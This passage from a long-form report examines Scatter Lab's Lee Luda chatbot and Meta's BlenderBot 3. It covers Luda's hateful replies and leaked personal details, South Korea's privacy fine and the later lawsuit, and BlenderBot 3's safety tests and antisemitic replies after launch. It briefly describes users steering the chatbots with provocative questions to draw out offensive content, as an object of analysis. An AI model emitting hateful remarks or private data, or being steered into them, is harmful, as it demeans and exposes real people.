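Users who believed they had trained Luda had some reason to think so. The software took account of up to ten turns, so a user who spent several messages steering the conversation towards sex or insults would see the replies change. Luda also had an "intimacy level" that depended on how a user talked to it, and Cho and colleagues include a post in which a user passes on a tip for raising that level. This would have looked like learning to the user, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests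 that one user's efforts changed the replies another user received.

Yoon describes an early version of Luda as based on XiaoIce, Tay's Chinese predecessor. The version that Scatter Lab released had a simpler design, and its weakness was different from Tay's best-documented one. Hostile users could not dictate sentences to Luda, as they could to Tay. They could only ask questions that brought up sentences already in its database. Banning every troll would have prevented many of Tay's worst tweets, but it would not have changed the sentences in Luda's database.

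Cho and colleagues found that Luda also brought up controversial content first in conversations with users who had no intention of testing it. These users were astonished and posted the results.

### What the screenshots can show

Luda's conversations were private, so almost everything the public knows about its replies comes from screenshots users chose to share. Cho and colleagues made the most careful study of them. They collected posts from a Luda board on DC Inside, a Korean forum similar to Reddit, between 1 and 8 January, before trolls arrived in large numbers. After removing duplicates, suspected fakes and unreadable images, they had 639 screenshots. Three researchers sorted these by conversation type and by whether the user was testing Luda.

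| What the screenshots contained | Share of 639 |
|---|---|
| Chat as with a friend or romantic partner | 42% |
| Sexual perversion or harassment | 14% |
| Hate speech or controversial social issues | 10% |
| Introductions and small games | 9% |
| Other | 26% |

In about half of the screenshots, the user was not testing Luda. The most common kind of test was technical, such as making typing errors on purpose to see whether Luda could handle them. So even on a board where people showed off their conversations, affectionate or ordinary chat was more common than abuse.

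The 10 percent in the table doesn't measure how many of Luda's replies were hateful. The researchers classified conversations mainly by what the user wrote, and that category includes political arguments as well as hate speech. They also agreed only moderately on which conversations belonged in it, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most importantly, people chose which replies to share, as they did with Tay, and the users of one forum may have little in common with the teenagers who made up most of Luda's audience.

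Chat screenshots are also easy to forge. In the August interview, Kim claimed that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". He offered no evidence, and he was answering a question about leaked personal data, so it is unclear whether he meant the hateful replies. If he did, his claim is hard to reconcile with January's apology, in which Scatter Lab treated the discriminatory remarks as real. The apology is better evidence that Luda made such remarks than any single screenshot, though it does not prove that every exchange newspapers printed was real.

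A genuine screenshot shows that Luda sent a particular reply after the visible messages. It may leave out earlier messages that steered the conversation, and it cannot show how many times the user tried before getting that reply or how often other people received something similar. Investigators could have checked this in Scatter Lab's logs. But the authorities were investigating the company's use of personal data, and *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (채, 2021) noted that nobody had reported any investigation of the remarks themselves.

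## The KakaoTalk messages and the Korean privacy regulator's findings

Scatter Lab got the messages through two apps it ran, Text At and Science of Love, where users could upload a KakaoTalk chat with a partner or a crush and get an analysis of the relationship. From February 2020 to January 2021, the company used those chats to build and run Lee Luda.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) investigated Scatter Lab for about 100 days. On 28 April 2021 it announced that the company had broken the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) in eight ways and ordered it to pay 103.3 million won, then about US$92,900. The PIPC had never before punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

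### From a dating app to a stranger's phone

Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the PIPC counted about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk sentences from about 600,000 users used for training, and about 100 million sentences in the response database.

Some English reports, including Yonhap's, give the larger figure as 9.4 billion conversations. That would mean more than 15,000 conversations per user, all uploaded to relationship apps. Fifteen thousand sentences per user is much more plausible, since a couple exchanging 50 a day would reach that number in about ten months.

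Each chat also included another person's messages. Suppose a woman uploaded a year of messages to find out whether her boyfriend was losing interest. She could have read the app's privacy policy, but he might never have heard of Science of Love, even though perhaps half of the sentences were his. Kim points out in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that Scatter Lab did not ask people like him for consent. Better wording in the privacy policy would not have solved this, because she could not consent on his behalf.

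In January 2021 Scatter Lab offered to delete the data of users who asked, but a man whose girlfriend had uploaded their chat would first have had to find out that she had done so. If a man instead uploaded his messages with a girlfriend in her twenties, her half of the chat suited Luda's persona. Jo does not say whether the response database included sentences from partners or only from the women who had used the apps.

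Luda's replies helped bring this to light. On 10 January, Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* described users of Science of Love complaining that their chats seemed to have leaked. People reported seeing real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders. Kim of The Korea Times also mentions addresses.

Such leaks are easy to explain because Luda retrieved stored sentences as replies. Friends who split a restaurant bill often send each other account numbers. If a user asked Luda where to send the money, a stored sentence containing a bank name and an account number would have fit the question well.

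Scatter Lab replied that it had de-identified all the data it used for training. Koo reports that by 15 January the company had added that the separate sentences in the database identified nobody, and that the conversation model stored only vectors (lists of numbers), so there was no risk of a leak.

Separating the sentences gives people some protection. A stranger would learn very little from "Minji is late again" without the rest of the chat, but a full address or an account number can identify someone without any context. The point about vectors is weaker still, because it concerns the model that chose the replies. The response database had to contain readable sentences for Luda to send.

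The reports of leaked details relied largely on what users said they had seen, and none of the PIPC's eight findings, as Jo lists them, is about a particular name or account number in a reply. The PIPC did find that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's software without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in the chats. That finding is about the training data, not the response database, but it contradicts the company's claim to have de-identified everything it trained on and makes the users' reports more credible.

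### What people agreed to by logging in

The PIPC opened its investigation on 12 January, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The next day its officials went to Scatter Lab's office in Seoul with staff from the Korea Internet & Security Agency. At about eleven that night, Scatter Lab apologised for its handling of data but maintained that there was "no legal issue" with the consent it had obtained, Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*.

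Scatter Lab argued that users had consented to the use of their data for Luda because both apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" as a purpose, and Luda was a new service. Users did not tick a box to accept this. Scatter Lab told them that by logging in they agreed to the privacy policy, and it treated every login as consent.

Four civic groups criticized the form of this consent on 13 January, as the investigation was starting. Choi, in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*, reports that they argued PIPA requires a company to get consent for each item separately. On this view, one login could not count as agreement to everything in a long document, however clear the document was.

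The PIPC also objected to the words "new service development", reasoning that they did not allow people to foresee that Scatter Lab would use their chats to develop and operate something like Luda. Using the chats this way restricted people's control over their own information and could harm them in ways they could not predict. The PIPC therefore concluded that Scatter Lab had used the data beyond the purpose for which it had collected it.

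Park (2021), in *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*, gives another reason, which seems to me the most persuasive. The PIPC doubted that users had agreed to a new service that could reveal the contents of their conversations to other people. Users of Science of Love might have expected Scatter Lab to study old chats to improve its advice, or even to build a second advice app, but very few would have expected their own sentences to appear on a stranger's phone.

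This reason applies much more to the response database than to training, since Luda could send only sentences from the database. The PIPC's conclusion covered both uses. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) describe the case as South Korea's first to raise the question of whether AI training falls outside the purpose for which a company collected personal data. Because Scatter Lab used the same chats for training and for the database, it is harder to tell how the PIPC would have treated a company that trained a model on old chats but never showed anyone a sentence from them.

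On 10 January, before the investigation began, Scatter Lab apologised for failing to notify users specifically that it would use their data for new services, and said it would add a notice and a confirmation step. The company evidently regarded the failure as poor communication, but the PIPC considered it a breach of the law.

### The eight violations

Jo's report groups the findings by service, and they come to eight as follows.

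| Where | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected personal data without clearly informing people and getting their consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Collected data on children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Processed information about people's sexual lives without separate consent |
| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to destroy the data of members who had left |
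| Text At and Science of Love | Failed to destroy, or store separately, the data of people inactive for over a year |
| Lee Luda | Collected data on children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Lee Luda | Used KakaoTalk sentences beyond the purpose of collection |
| GitHub | Published pseudonymised data that included identifying details |

Five of the eight violations concern the two apps, and Scatter Lab could have committed them without making a chatbot. The investigation began with Luda and found that the company had been careless with personal data for some time.

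The first and seventh violations both involve consent, but at different stages. Scatter Lab did not explain itself properly when it collected the data, and it later used the data for something its users had not agreed to. A company could make either mistake without the other. For instance, if Scatter Lab had used a clear consent form about relationship advice, it would have collected the chats lawfully, but it would still have needed new consent to use them for Luda.

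None of the services checked its users' ages. Yonhap gives the PIPC's figures for children under 14 as 48,000 on Text At, 120,000 on Science of Love and 39,000 on Luda, where they made up about one in twenty users. The total is 207,000, though a child who used more than one service may be counted more than once.

Perhaps more surprisingly, 120,000 children used Science of Love, an app that analysed romantic relationships. A 13-year-old who uploaded a chat with a classmate would also have handed over the classmate's messages, and the classmate was quite possibly under 14 too. The PIPC's figures count the children who used the services, so they would not include such a classmate.

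The third finding is about information on people's sex lives, for which a company needs consent separate from its general consent. Scatter Lab had reason to expect such material, since people who want an app to analyse a relationship may well upload messages about sex. Logging in, which supposedly counted as consent to everything in the privacy policy, could not also count as this separate consent.

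The next two findings concern records that Scatter Lab should have deleted or stored separately. Someone who closed a Science of Love account after a breakup would reasonably assume that the company had also deleted the chats. Jo does not say whether sentences from closed accounts ended up in Luda.

The last violation took place on GitHub, a code-sharing website, where Scatter Lab kept AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences publicly available from October 2019 to January 2021. The sentences contained 22 names without surnames, 34 place names, people's gender, and whether they were writing to a friend or a lover. Future of Privacy Forum describes the locations as "excluding districts and neighborhoods", but Park, writing in Korean, says they did identify districts and neighbourhoods, and Jo agrees. That detail would make people easier to recognise. A colleague might recognise "Minji from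 Seongsu-dong, who is going out with the man she is writing to" more easily than if the text placed her only in Seoul.

Scatter Lab had already admitted to this one in January. According to Cho, the company said the file was a sample for internal testing, with about 1,700 sentences from 100 chat sessions. A program had removed real names but missed some. Scatter Lab then made the page private, after the file had been public for well over a year. Neither Cho nor Jo explains why the company's count of 1,700 sentences differs from the PIPC's 1,431.

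None of the eight violations concerns hateful speech. News coverage of Luda prompted the PIPC to investigate, and accounts of the fine usually mention Luda's offensive replies, but the PIPC was enforcing a law on personal data. Scatter Lab would have committed the same eight violations if Luda had been polite to everyone. If the company had instead paid writers to invent the response database, the PIPC could not have objected that the sentences came from private chats, however vile they were.

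The two problems also needed separate fixes. Luda's remark about lesbians, as users reported it, contained no name, address or phone number, so even a perfect program for removing personal details would have left it in the database. A filter for insults would not have been designed to block an account number.

### The money and the orders

Of the 103.3 million won, 55.5 million was a surcharge and the other 47.8 million was a fine. Jo and Yonhap report these sums but do not divide them among the eight violations, so it is unclear how much was for Luda and how much for the apps. The total comes to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users.

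On 16 March, while the case was still open, the PIPC could charge a company at most 3 percent of the sales related to a violation, Jo reports in *Increased Penalties for Violating Companies Reflect Overseas Cases*. The PIPC wanted to raise the limit to 3 percent of a company's total sales. At a press briefing that day, its chair, Yoon Jong-in, defended the increase by pointing to the European Union's limit of 4 percent of global sales. A limit based on related sales keeps the surcharge low when a company misuses data to build a new product, because the product has had little time to make sales; Luda had been online for less than three weeks.

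The PIPC also issued corrective orders, which Jo and Park both mention but do not list. Scatter Lab promised to carry them out and, according to Yonhap, said it was working to restrict its services for children under 14 and to protect personal data better.

Scatter Lab decided in January to discard Luda's database and conversation model, but not the chats it had used to make them. Koo reports that the company would delete those chats only for users who asked, although many users had demanded that it destroy everything. The PIPC apparently did not order Scatter Lab to destroy the model. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts this case with one from January 2025 in which the regulator ordered a company to erase a model.

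### Why the experts disagreed about pseudonymised data

Before deciding, the PIPC held several meetings and consulted people from industry, law, universities and civic groups. Yoon Jong-in said afterwards that even the experts had disagreed and that there had been "more intense debate than ever before". He did not say who took which side. Lawyers and campaigners were arguing publicly about how PIPA treated pseudonymised data, which probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

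Pseudonymisation means processing personal data so that nobody can identify a person without additional information. A hospital might replace each patient's name with a number and lock away the list that matches numbers to names. Under Article 28-2 of PIPA, a company may process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research, archiving in the public interest "etc." (English text in *Special Cases concerning Pseudonymized Information*, 2024). If Scatter Lab had qualified, it could have used the sentences without asking anyone, and the argument over the login would hardly have mattered.

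To qualify, though, Scatter Lab's commercial chatbot would have had to fit one of those purposes. The law firm Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회의 '이루다' 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), a newsletter for companies affected by the decision, states that PIPA allows pseudonymisation for developing new services. The relevant article of the act does not mention new services, so the firm was presumably reading "scientific research", or perhaps "etc.", broadly.

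The dispute was partly about what the law meant, but some campaigners also objected to the law itself. Asia Economy quotes civil society groups complaining that the Data 3 Laws, the package of amendments that introduced the exception for pseudonymised data, had broadly permitted the commercial use of personal information without consent.

Even the broad reading would not have helped Scatter Lab much. The amended Act took effect on 5 August 2020, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation, *Personal Information Protection Act* (2020). Scatter Lab had started using the chats for Luda in February, so for the first six months it had no such exception. After August it still had to pseudonymise the data first, but the PIPC found that it had trained Luda's software on names, phone numbers and addresses.

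The PIPC treated the sentences in the GitHub file differently, as pseudonymised data, because a program had removed most of the names. It applied the second paragraph of Article 28-2, which forbids a company from including information that could be used to identify an individual when it gives pseudonymised data to a third party. Anyone could open the file, so Scatter Lab had in effect given it to third parties. The company broke the law because it published the file before it had finished pseudonymising the data.

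In his article, Park, a partner at Shin & Kim, describes a problem for companies that hold unstructured data, such as text, speech and photographs. A company often thinks of a use for its data long after collecting it, when it is difficult to go back and ask everyone for consent. So it asks for vague consent at the start, and the regulator later rejects that consent because it was vague, as happened to Scatter Lab. The company can pseudonymise the data instead, but Park argues that finding and removing every personal detail in free text is very hard in practice.

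Personal information is hard to remove from chat messages. A programmer can remove the names from a customer table by deleting one column, but a chat message can identify people without naming them. "I'm outside the bakery opposite your sister's school" contains no name or number, yet it may reveal where a particular family lives. Names are hard to delete automatically because many are also ordinary words. "Iruda", Luda's name in Korean, is a verb meaning "to achieve", so a program that deleted it everywhere would damage many harmless sentences.

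After automatic filtering, the GitHub file still contained 22 names in 1,431 sentences, or about one in every 65. If Scatter Lab had used the same filter on the response database with the same success, about 1.5 million names would have remained among the 100 million sentences. This is a rough estimate because the two collections may have differed, but it shows why removing most of the names was not enough.

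Human readers would have caught more. At ten seconds a sentence, one person could have checked the GitHub file in four hours, and it is hard to see why nobody at Scatter Lab did so before publishing it. Checking the response database at the same speed would have taken one person about 140 years of full-time work, so Park's objection is fair there, but it is a poor excuse for not checking the GitHub file.

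Park argues that a company cannot remove every personal detail, but this is a poor excuse for leaving in phone numbers, which follow such regular patterns that a simple program can find nearly all of them. The PIPC found that Scatter Lab had not removed such details from the training data at all. A company that had made a serious attempt and missed a few nicknames would have been in a much better position. Park thinks the law should spare companies that fail without intent or gross negligence, but adds that a company may struggle to judge how thorough it has to be.

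Park considered whether a regulatory sandbox, which exempts new products from certain rules for a limited time, could solve this problem. He concluded that sandboxes suit ordinary regulations better than rules protecting an individual's rights, and called for legislation defining fair use of data. Another possible conclusion, which Park does not draw, is that a company unable to remove the personal details from 100 million private sentences can choose not to send those sentences to strangers.

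Scatter Lab later argued in court that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training Luda was scientific research. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court rejected both arguments in June 2025.

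## The users' lawsuit against Scatter Lab and the rules that followed

The 103.3 million won that Scatter Lab had to pay in 2021 included no compensation, so people whose messages had ended up in Luda had to sue if they wanted any. Some began preparing a case three months before the PIPC announced its decision. A court ruled in their favour in June 2025, and Scatter Lab appealed.

### From a sign-up page to a judgment

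By 6 p.m. on 21 January 2021, 286 people had applied to join the lawsuit through Hwanan Saramdeul ("angry people"), a Korean website for joint claims. Kang reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that the law firm Taerim expected about 300 participants at first and would consider recruiting more later.

The claimants first asked a court to preserve the evidence. Scatter Lab planned to destroy Luda's response database and conversation model once the PIPC had finished investigating. Many users wanted them destroyed, but a claimant might need the database to prove that it had contained her messages. The request covered the 100 million sentences in the database and the much larger collection of chats from which Scatter Lab had selected them.

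This was a sensible precaution. The Asia Business Daily's *Court Recognizes 'Yogiotte' Liability for Damages Over Customer Data Leak* describes a 2022 ruling against an accommodation-booking company over a data leak, in which 12 plaintiffs got nothing because they could not prove that the leak had harmed them. Taerim's clients also planned to wait for the PIPC's findings before claiming damages. PIPC officials could inspect Scatter Lab's office, but the clients, a few hundred former users of a dating app, could not.

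Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the Korean firm Kim & Chang, explains that PIPA has no class action for damages and people have to bring individual claims. English-language reports nevertheless call the Scatter Lab case a class action. Users who had not sued could not expect a payment, even if Scatter Lab had treated their chats in the same way, whereas one judgment in an American class action can cover everyone in the same position, including people who never signed up.

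The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users on 12 June 2025 (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer ordered to compensate victims in privacy-breach class action*). The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, or about US$73 to $290 (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

The range probably reflects what each person's messages contained. PIPA gives extra protection to information about people's sex lives, which only some couples' chats would have contained. In the accommodation case, the court also varied its awards, from 50,000 to 400,000 won, according to how badly the leak had affected each plaintiff. It considered hotel bookings highly sensitive because they reveal much about private life, and messages between lovers surely reveal more. However, the published summary of the Scatter Lab judgment, Hogan Lovells'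 *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*, does not match sums to types of data or give the number of successful claimants.

The highest Scatter Lab award, 400,000 won, was generous by Korean standards, while the lowest, 100,000 won, was typical. Asia Today reported in May 2026 that courts often award each victim of a large data leak 100,000 won, as they did after breaches at three credit card companies in 2014 and the online retailer Interpark in 2016. That month, an appeal court awarded the same amount to a customer of the travel agency Modetour, partly because the stolen names and phone numbers had little to do with private life or credit.

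### Pseudonymised data and "scientific research"

Scatter Lab relied on PIPA's exception for pseudonymised data, which required it to show both that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot was scientific research. The court rejected both arguments. It also found that Scatter Lab had failed to obtain clear, meaningful consent from users.

Hogan Lovells reports these conclusions without the judges' reasoning, but the pseudonymisation argument probably failed because of the personal details the PIPC had found in the training data. According to Shin & Kim, the PIPC also objected that Scatter Lab had used KakaoTalk sentences in the response database without pseudonymising them.

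Even removing part of each name may not be enough to prevent identification. In March 2026, Herald Business reported on a case in which a former member of parliament had given an animal rights group a list of dog farms. She had replaced all but the first character of each farm's name, but the group worked out the names and put the farms on an online map. An appeal court upheld awards of 100,000 won to each of 20 farm owners, noting that most of the farms were named after their owners and that the list included addresses. This judgment came after the one against Scatter Lab and was itself under appeal, so it cannot settle Scatter Lab's case. But it suggests that a court will consider whether readers can still recognise people, however the data's owner describes the data.

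The "scientific research" argument was more plausible. Developing a language model involves experiments, and Shin & Kim had read the exception broadly enough to cover new commercial services. But Scatter Lab also sent the messages to hundreds of thousands of users as part of a product, which is hard to describe as research. A court could accept that training the software was research and still object to the response database.

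The court rejected both arguments, so it's hard to know how much the judgment would affect a company that had removed the personal details properly. Such a company could still argue that its training was research.

Five weeks later, South Korea's Supreme Court issued a ruling more favourable to companies, *2024다210554 처리정지* (2025). Five customers of a telecommunications company had sued to stop it from pseudonymising their data for research, statistics or archiving. The Seoul High Court ruled in their favour in 2023, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and sent the case back. The case concerned whether customers can opt out, and the court did not decide whether building a commercial chatbot counts as research.

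Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025. Hogan Lovells listed the appeal as pending in April 2026, and there appears to be no report of a decision since. An appeal court could still reduce the awards in the June judgment or accept one of the defences.

### 172 won or 400,000 won

The PIPC's penalty came to about 172 won per user, so a claimant's award of 400,000 won was more than 2,300 times that amount. This might suggest that companies have much more to fear from their users than from the regulator.

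If 300 people each received the maximum award, Scatter Lab would owe 120 million won, only slightly more than the penalty and equal to 200 won for each of the 600,000 users. If all 300 received the minimum, it would owe 30 million won, less than a third of the penalty. These figures are rough, since the number of claimants may have changed after January 2021 and some may have lost.

A lawsuit would be frightening for Scatter Lab if most users joined it. Paying 100,000 won to each of 600,000 users would cost the company 60 billion won, almost 600 times the penalty. But the initial group was about one user in 2,000. Asia Today points out that a person suing over a leak has to pay court fees, delivery costs and a lawyer, perhaps for years, to win 100,000 won. A joint lawsuit spreads some of these costs, but people still have to hear about it and sign up.

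The delay also weakens the threat. Scatter Lab began using the chats for Luda in February 2020, and the court did not order it to pay until more than five years later. A start-up running out of money may not worry much about a bill that far off.

The penalty per user is also a poor measure of how seriously a regulator took a case. The closest comparison is probably KakaoPay, a payment company that gave the Chinese payment service Alipay information on 40.45 million people. Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, reports that a court upheld a penalty of about 6 billion won and found that people had not consented. That is even less per person than Scatter Lab's penalty. By contrast, the messaging company Kakao had to pay 15.1 billion won over about 65,000 leaked records and lost its challenge in January 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Loses Lawsuit Challenging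 Fine for 'Personal Information Leak'*. The other figures in this table come from Asia Today and Chambers.

| Company | What happened | Penalty in won | People or records | Won per person or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KakaoPay | Gave customers' data to Alipay | About 6 billion | 40.45 million | About 148 |
| Scatter Lab | Misused private chats and broke other privacy rules | 103.3 million | 600,000 | About 172 |
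| Modetour | Hackers stole names and phone numbers | 757.2 million | 3.06 million | About 247 |
| A telecommunications carrier | Leaked users' data | 134.7 billion | Over 23 million | Under 5,900 |
| Kakao | Leaked data on users of its open chatrooms | 15.1 billion | About 65,000 | About 232,000 |

The amounts vary so much largely because the PIPC does not set penalties per victim. Chambers explains that the cap on a surcharge depends on the company's revenue, and the PIPC then adjusts the amount for factors such as how long the violation lasted, what the company gained and whether it put things right. A huge company can pay a large sum over a small leak, while a start-up with little revenue can pay very little for misusing hundreds of thousands of people's chats.

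Scatter Lab probably lost more from having to take Luda offline and discard the software than from the penalty. But public anger over the hateful replies contributed to that loss, so privacy law wasn't the only cause. To find out whether the penalty or the lawsuit deterred other companies, somebody would have to compare how Korean developers obtained their training data before and after the case, because the cost per user doesn't measure deterrence.

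### Higher surcharges

In January 2021, civic groups quoted by Asia Economy called the Luda case a disaster and urged the government to write clear, specific rules quickly. South Korea has since raised its penalties and issued a good deal of AI guidance, but much of this had other causes.

The PIPC was already seeking the first increase when it fined Scatter Lab, so the fine cannot have prompted it. Since 2023 the limit has been 3 percent of total revenue instead of related sales, minus any revenue the company proves is unrelated. Chambers says surcharges have been rising because companies now have to supply that proof. Under this rule, Scatter Lab would have had to show which of its sales were unrelated to the chats, instead of the PIPC having to show which were related.

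The next increase was to 10 percent of turnover. The law firm Daeryun told its clients in December 2025 that a bill to make this change had passed a parliamentary committee, and warned of heavier sanctions for large leaks, repeated violations and failure to carry out corrective orders. Asia Today reported in May 2026 that the PIPC would start applying the higher limit that September to companies responsible for repeated or serious leaks. That date has now passed, but the report was published four months earlier, so it doesn't establish that the rule took effect on time.

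The 10 percent limit probably would not have applied to Scatter Lab anyway. This was the company's first penalty over Luda, and its main offence was using people's chats for a purpose they had not agreed to. If the new rule covers only repeated or serious leaks, a company that trains a model on private messages without permission could still face the 3 percent limit.

### Guidance for AI developers

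The PIPC published a self-checklist for AI services in 2021, the year it fined Scatter Lab. The timing suggests that the checklist and the fine were connected, but the later guides responded to newer problems. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's report *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025) describes two of them.

A guide from July 2024 covers publicly available personal information, such as a public post that mentions someone by name. A developer may train on this information without consent if its legitimate interest clearly outweighs the person's rights and it takes safety measures. The guide would not have helped Scatter Lab, because the KakaoTalk messages it used were private conversations between couples.

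The August 2025 guide on generative AI addresses what went wrong with Luda much more directly, although KLRI attributes the guide to the spread of generative AI. It recommends that developers check where their training data came from, remove or pseudonymise identifying and sensitive details, and limit how much personal data a model memorises. It also recommends filtering inputs and outputs with tools that automatically detect and block personal data. An output filter could have stopped Luda from sending a bank account number even if Scatter Lab had missed it in the database, but it would not have made the company's use of the messages lawful.

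Such guidance isn't legally binding, but according to Chambers, regulators use it as the practical standard when enforcing the law. The PIPC also offers a preliminary review, in which it works with companies to resolve legal doubts while they are still planning a product. If this review had existed in 2020, Scatter Lab could have asked whether "new service development" covered a chatbot that would send one user's messages to another.

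These rules deal less with discrimination than with privacy. According to KLRI, the National Human Rights Commission issued guidelines in April 2022 recommending that developers inspect and adjust their data and keep monitoring AI systems for biased results. The guidelines are more relevant to Luda's remarks about lesbians and disabled people than anything in the PIPC's decision. South Korea's general AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell people when a service uses generative AI, but Luda's users already knew they were talking to an AI. The law relies on PIPA for personal data.

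Some politicians want to loosen PIPA for AI developers. KLRI describes bills that would let companies reuse personal data for AI without new consent, and without pseudonymising it, if the PIPC approved in advance. A company would have to show that pseudonymised data would make the work difficult, provide stronger safeguards, and serve a public or social interest with very little risk of unfairly harming anyone. Supporters worry that South Korea will fall behind in AI, and developers complain that they don't know when they can lawfully use data without consent.

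These bills would address the problem Park raised in 2021, that companies often think of a use for data long after collecting it. But they would cover only lawfully collected data, and the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had collected its users' chats unlawfully.

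## BlenderBot 3: what Meta measured after release

Meta was more open than Scatter Lab about wanting people's conversations. Visitors to the BlenderBot 3 demo had to accept terms that allowed Meta to release their chats for research, though they could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the collection. Enough people shared their chats for Meta to work out how often users objected to BlenderBot 3's replies, which no outsider can do for Tay or Lee Luda. The first figures after the launch are dated 8 August 2022, three days later, when screenshots of antisemitic replies were already circulating.

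### A language model with a search engine

Meta AI built BlenderBot 3 from OPT-175B, a language model it had already released. It had trained OPT-175B on roughly 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), including a large collection of Reddit discussions. Shuster and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about four million examples, many of them conversations between paid crowdworkers. The same model did every job except searching, which was handled by the search engine Mojeek. A code added to the model's input marked which job it was doing.

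Copying passages from search results made BlenderBot 3 more current but not obviously more accurate. Shuster and colleagues had hoped that copying would reduce fabrication, but a copied passage could be old or wrong. They compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that had no search engine, on questions about people and events in the news in July 2022. In comparisons that were not ties, evaluators judged BlenderBot 3 more up to date 82 percent of the time but more truthful only 51 percent of the time.

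Meta had trained BlenderBot 2 itself to avoid unsafe replies. For BlenderBot 3 it relied on a separate safety classifier, because its tests suggested that this was safer and just as engaging. Meta also trained BlenderBot 3 on conversations in which a speaker recovers politely after saying something offensive. As a final safeguard, users could give a reply a thumbs-down and choose a reason such as "Rude / Inappropriate", after which BlenderBot 3 apologised.

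### Tests before the launch

Before the launch, Shuster and colleagues ran Safety Bench, a collection of safety tests for chatbots, on the model without the website's filters. In one test, three automatic tools (a safety classifier, a list of banned words and a service that scores toxicity) checked the model's replies to different kinds of message. In another, the model answered hateful statements researchers had constructed for the test. The table gives the percentage of replies flagged by at least one tool or, in the last column, by the classifier.

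| Model | Harmless messages | Unsafe messages | Unsafe messages meant to provoke | Hateful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First BlenderBot | 2.8 | 26.1 | 16.1 | 6.5 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion parameters | 5.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 | 13.9 |
| OPT-175B | 5.0 | 38.9 | 22.2 | 69.8 |
| OPT-175B with sample conversations | 6.7 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 43.1 |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion parameters | 1.1 | 21.7 | 27.8 | 42.6 |

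The large BlenderBot 3 did best with harmless messages and with unsafe ones that weren't meant to trick it. It did much worse than the first BlenderBot with provocative messages. The percentages in the first three columns are all multiples of 1/180, so each is probably based on 180 messages. If so, 1.1 percent is two replies and 27.8 percent is 50.

Shuster and colleagues concluded that the large model was mostly safer than the other models. The last column seems to conflict with that, since the classifier flagged the large model's replies to hateful statements more than six times as often as the first BlenderBot's. The large model did better on another measure in the same test, giving the smallest share of replies with a positive tone, which is a crude sign of agreement. A larger model may be better at continuing in the spirit of what it has just read, which is harmful when that text is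 hateful.

Website users would have seen fewer of these replies because the filters blocked some of them. But Meta counted unsafe replies partly with a classifier much like the one used to filter replies on the website. The two classifiers would often have missed the same replies, so the test was worst at detecting the unsafe replies that reached the public.

A trial with real people was therefore more informative. Before announcing the demo, Meta advertised it to a limited number of users, who flagged about 15 of 9,197 replies (0.16 percent) as rude or inappropriate. Shuster and colleagues also printed two of their own conversations, one about kidney transplants, in which bad replies had got past the filters. So Meta knew before the launch that the filters missed some bad replies, and it warned users in the terms that BlenderBot 3 could make untrue or offensive statements.

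### The first weekend

The demo opened to the public on Friday, 5 August. That day, a Twitter user named Max Woolf wrote that the chatbot had "opinions about its CEO", in a post reproduced by Information Age. Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, collected several of these opinions, which ranged from calling Mark Zuckerberg "a good businessman" and "great and a very smart man" to calling him "a bad person" and "too creepy and manipulative".

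Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, posted more serious examples over the weekend. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) describes screenshots in which BlenderBot 3 wrote that Donald Trump was still president and that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Meyer also mentions a claim that American rabbis had advocated a "final solution" in 1940. Other replies were merely odd, such as BlenderBot 3's claims to be a Christian and a plumber.

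### The model, the search results and the user

Replies like these could have come from the model's training, from a web page the search engine had found, or from the way the user worded the question. Outsiders could only guess at the cause with Tay, but BlenderBot 3's users could click on a reply to see whether the software had searched, what it had searched for and which passage it had used. A screenshot of that panel would have shown the cause in many cases, but neither Hearing nor Meyer mentions one.

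BlenderBot 3 may have claimed that Trump was still president without running a search. Two of the main text collections behind OPT date from 2019 and 2020, when Trump was president, so a model relying on its training data could easily have got this wrong. A search would probably have corrected the mistake, unless it turned up an old article. A user could also have prompted it by asking what President Trump was doing this week. BlenderBot 3 reportedly repeated election denial claims as well, but old text is a poor explanation for those, because disputing the result required either text written after the vote or a user who brought the subject up.

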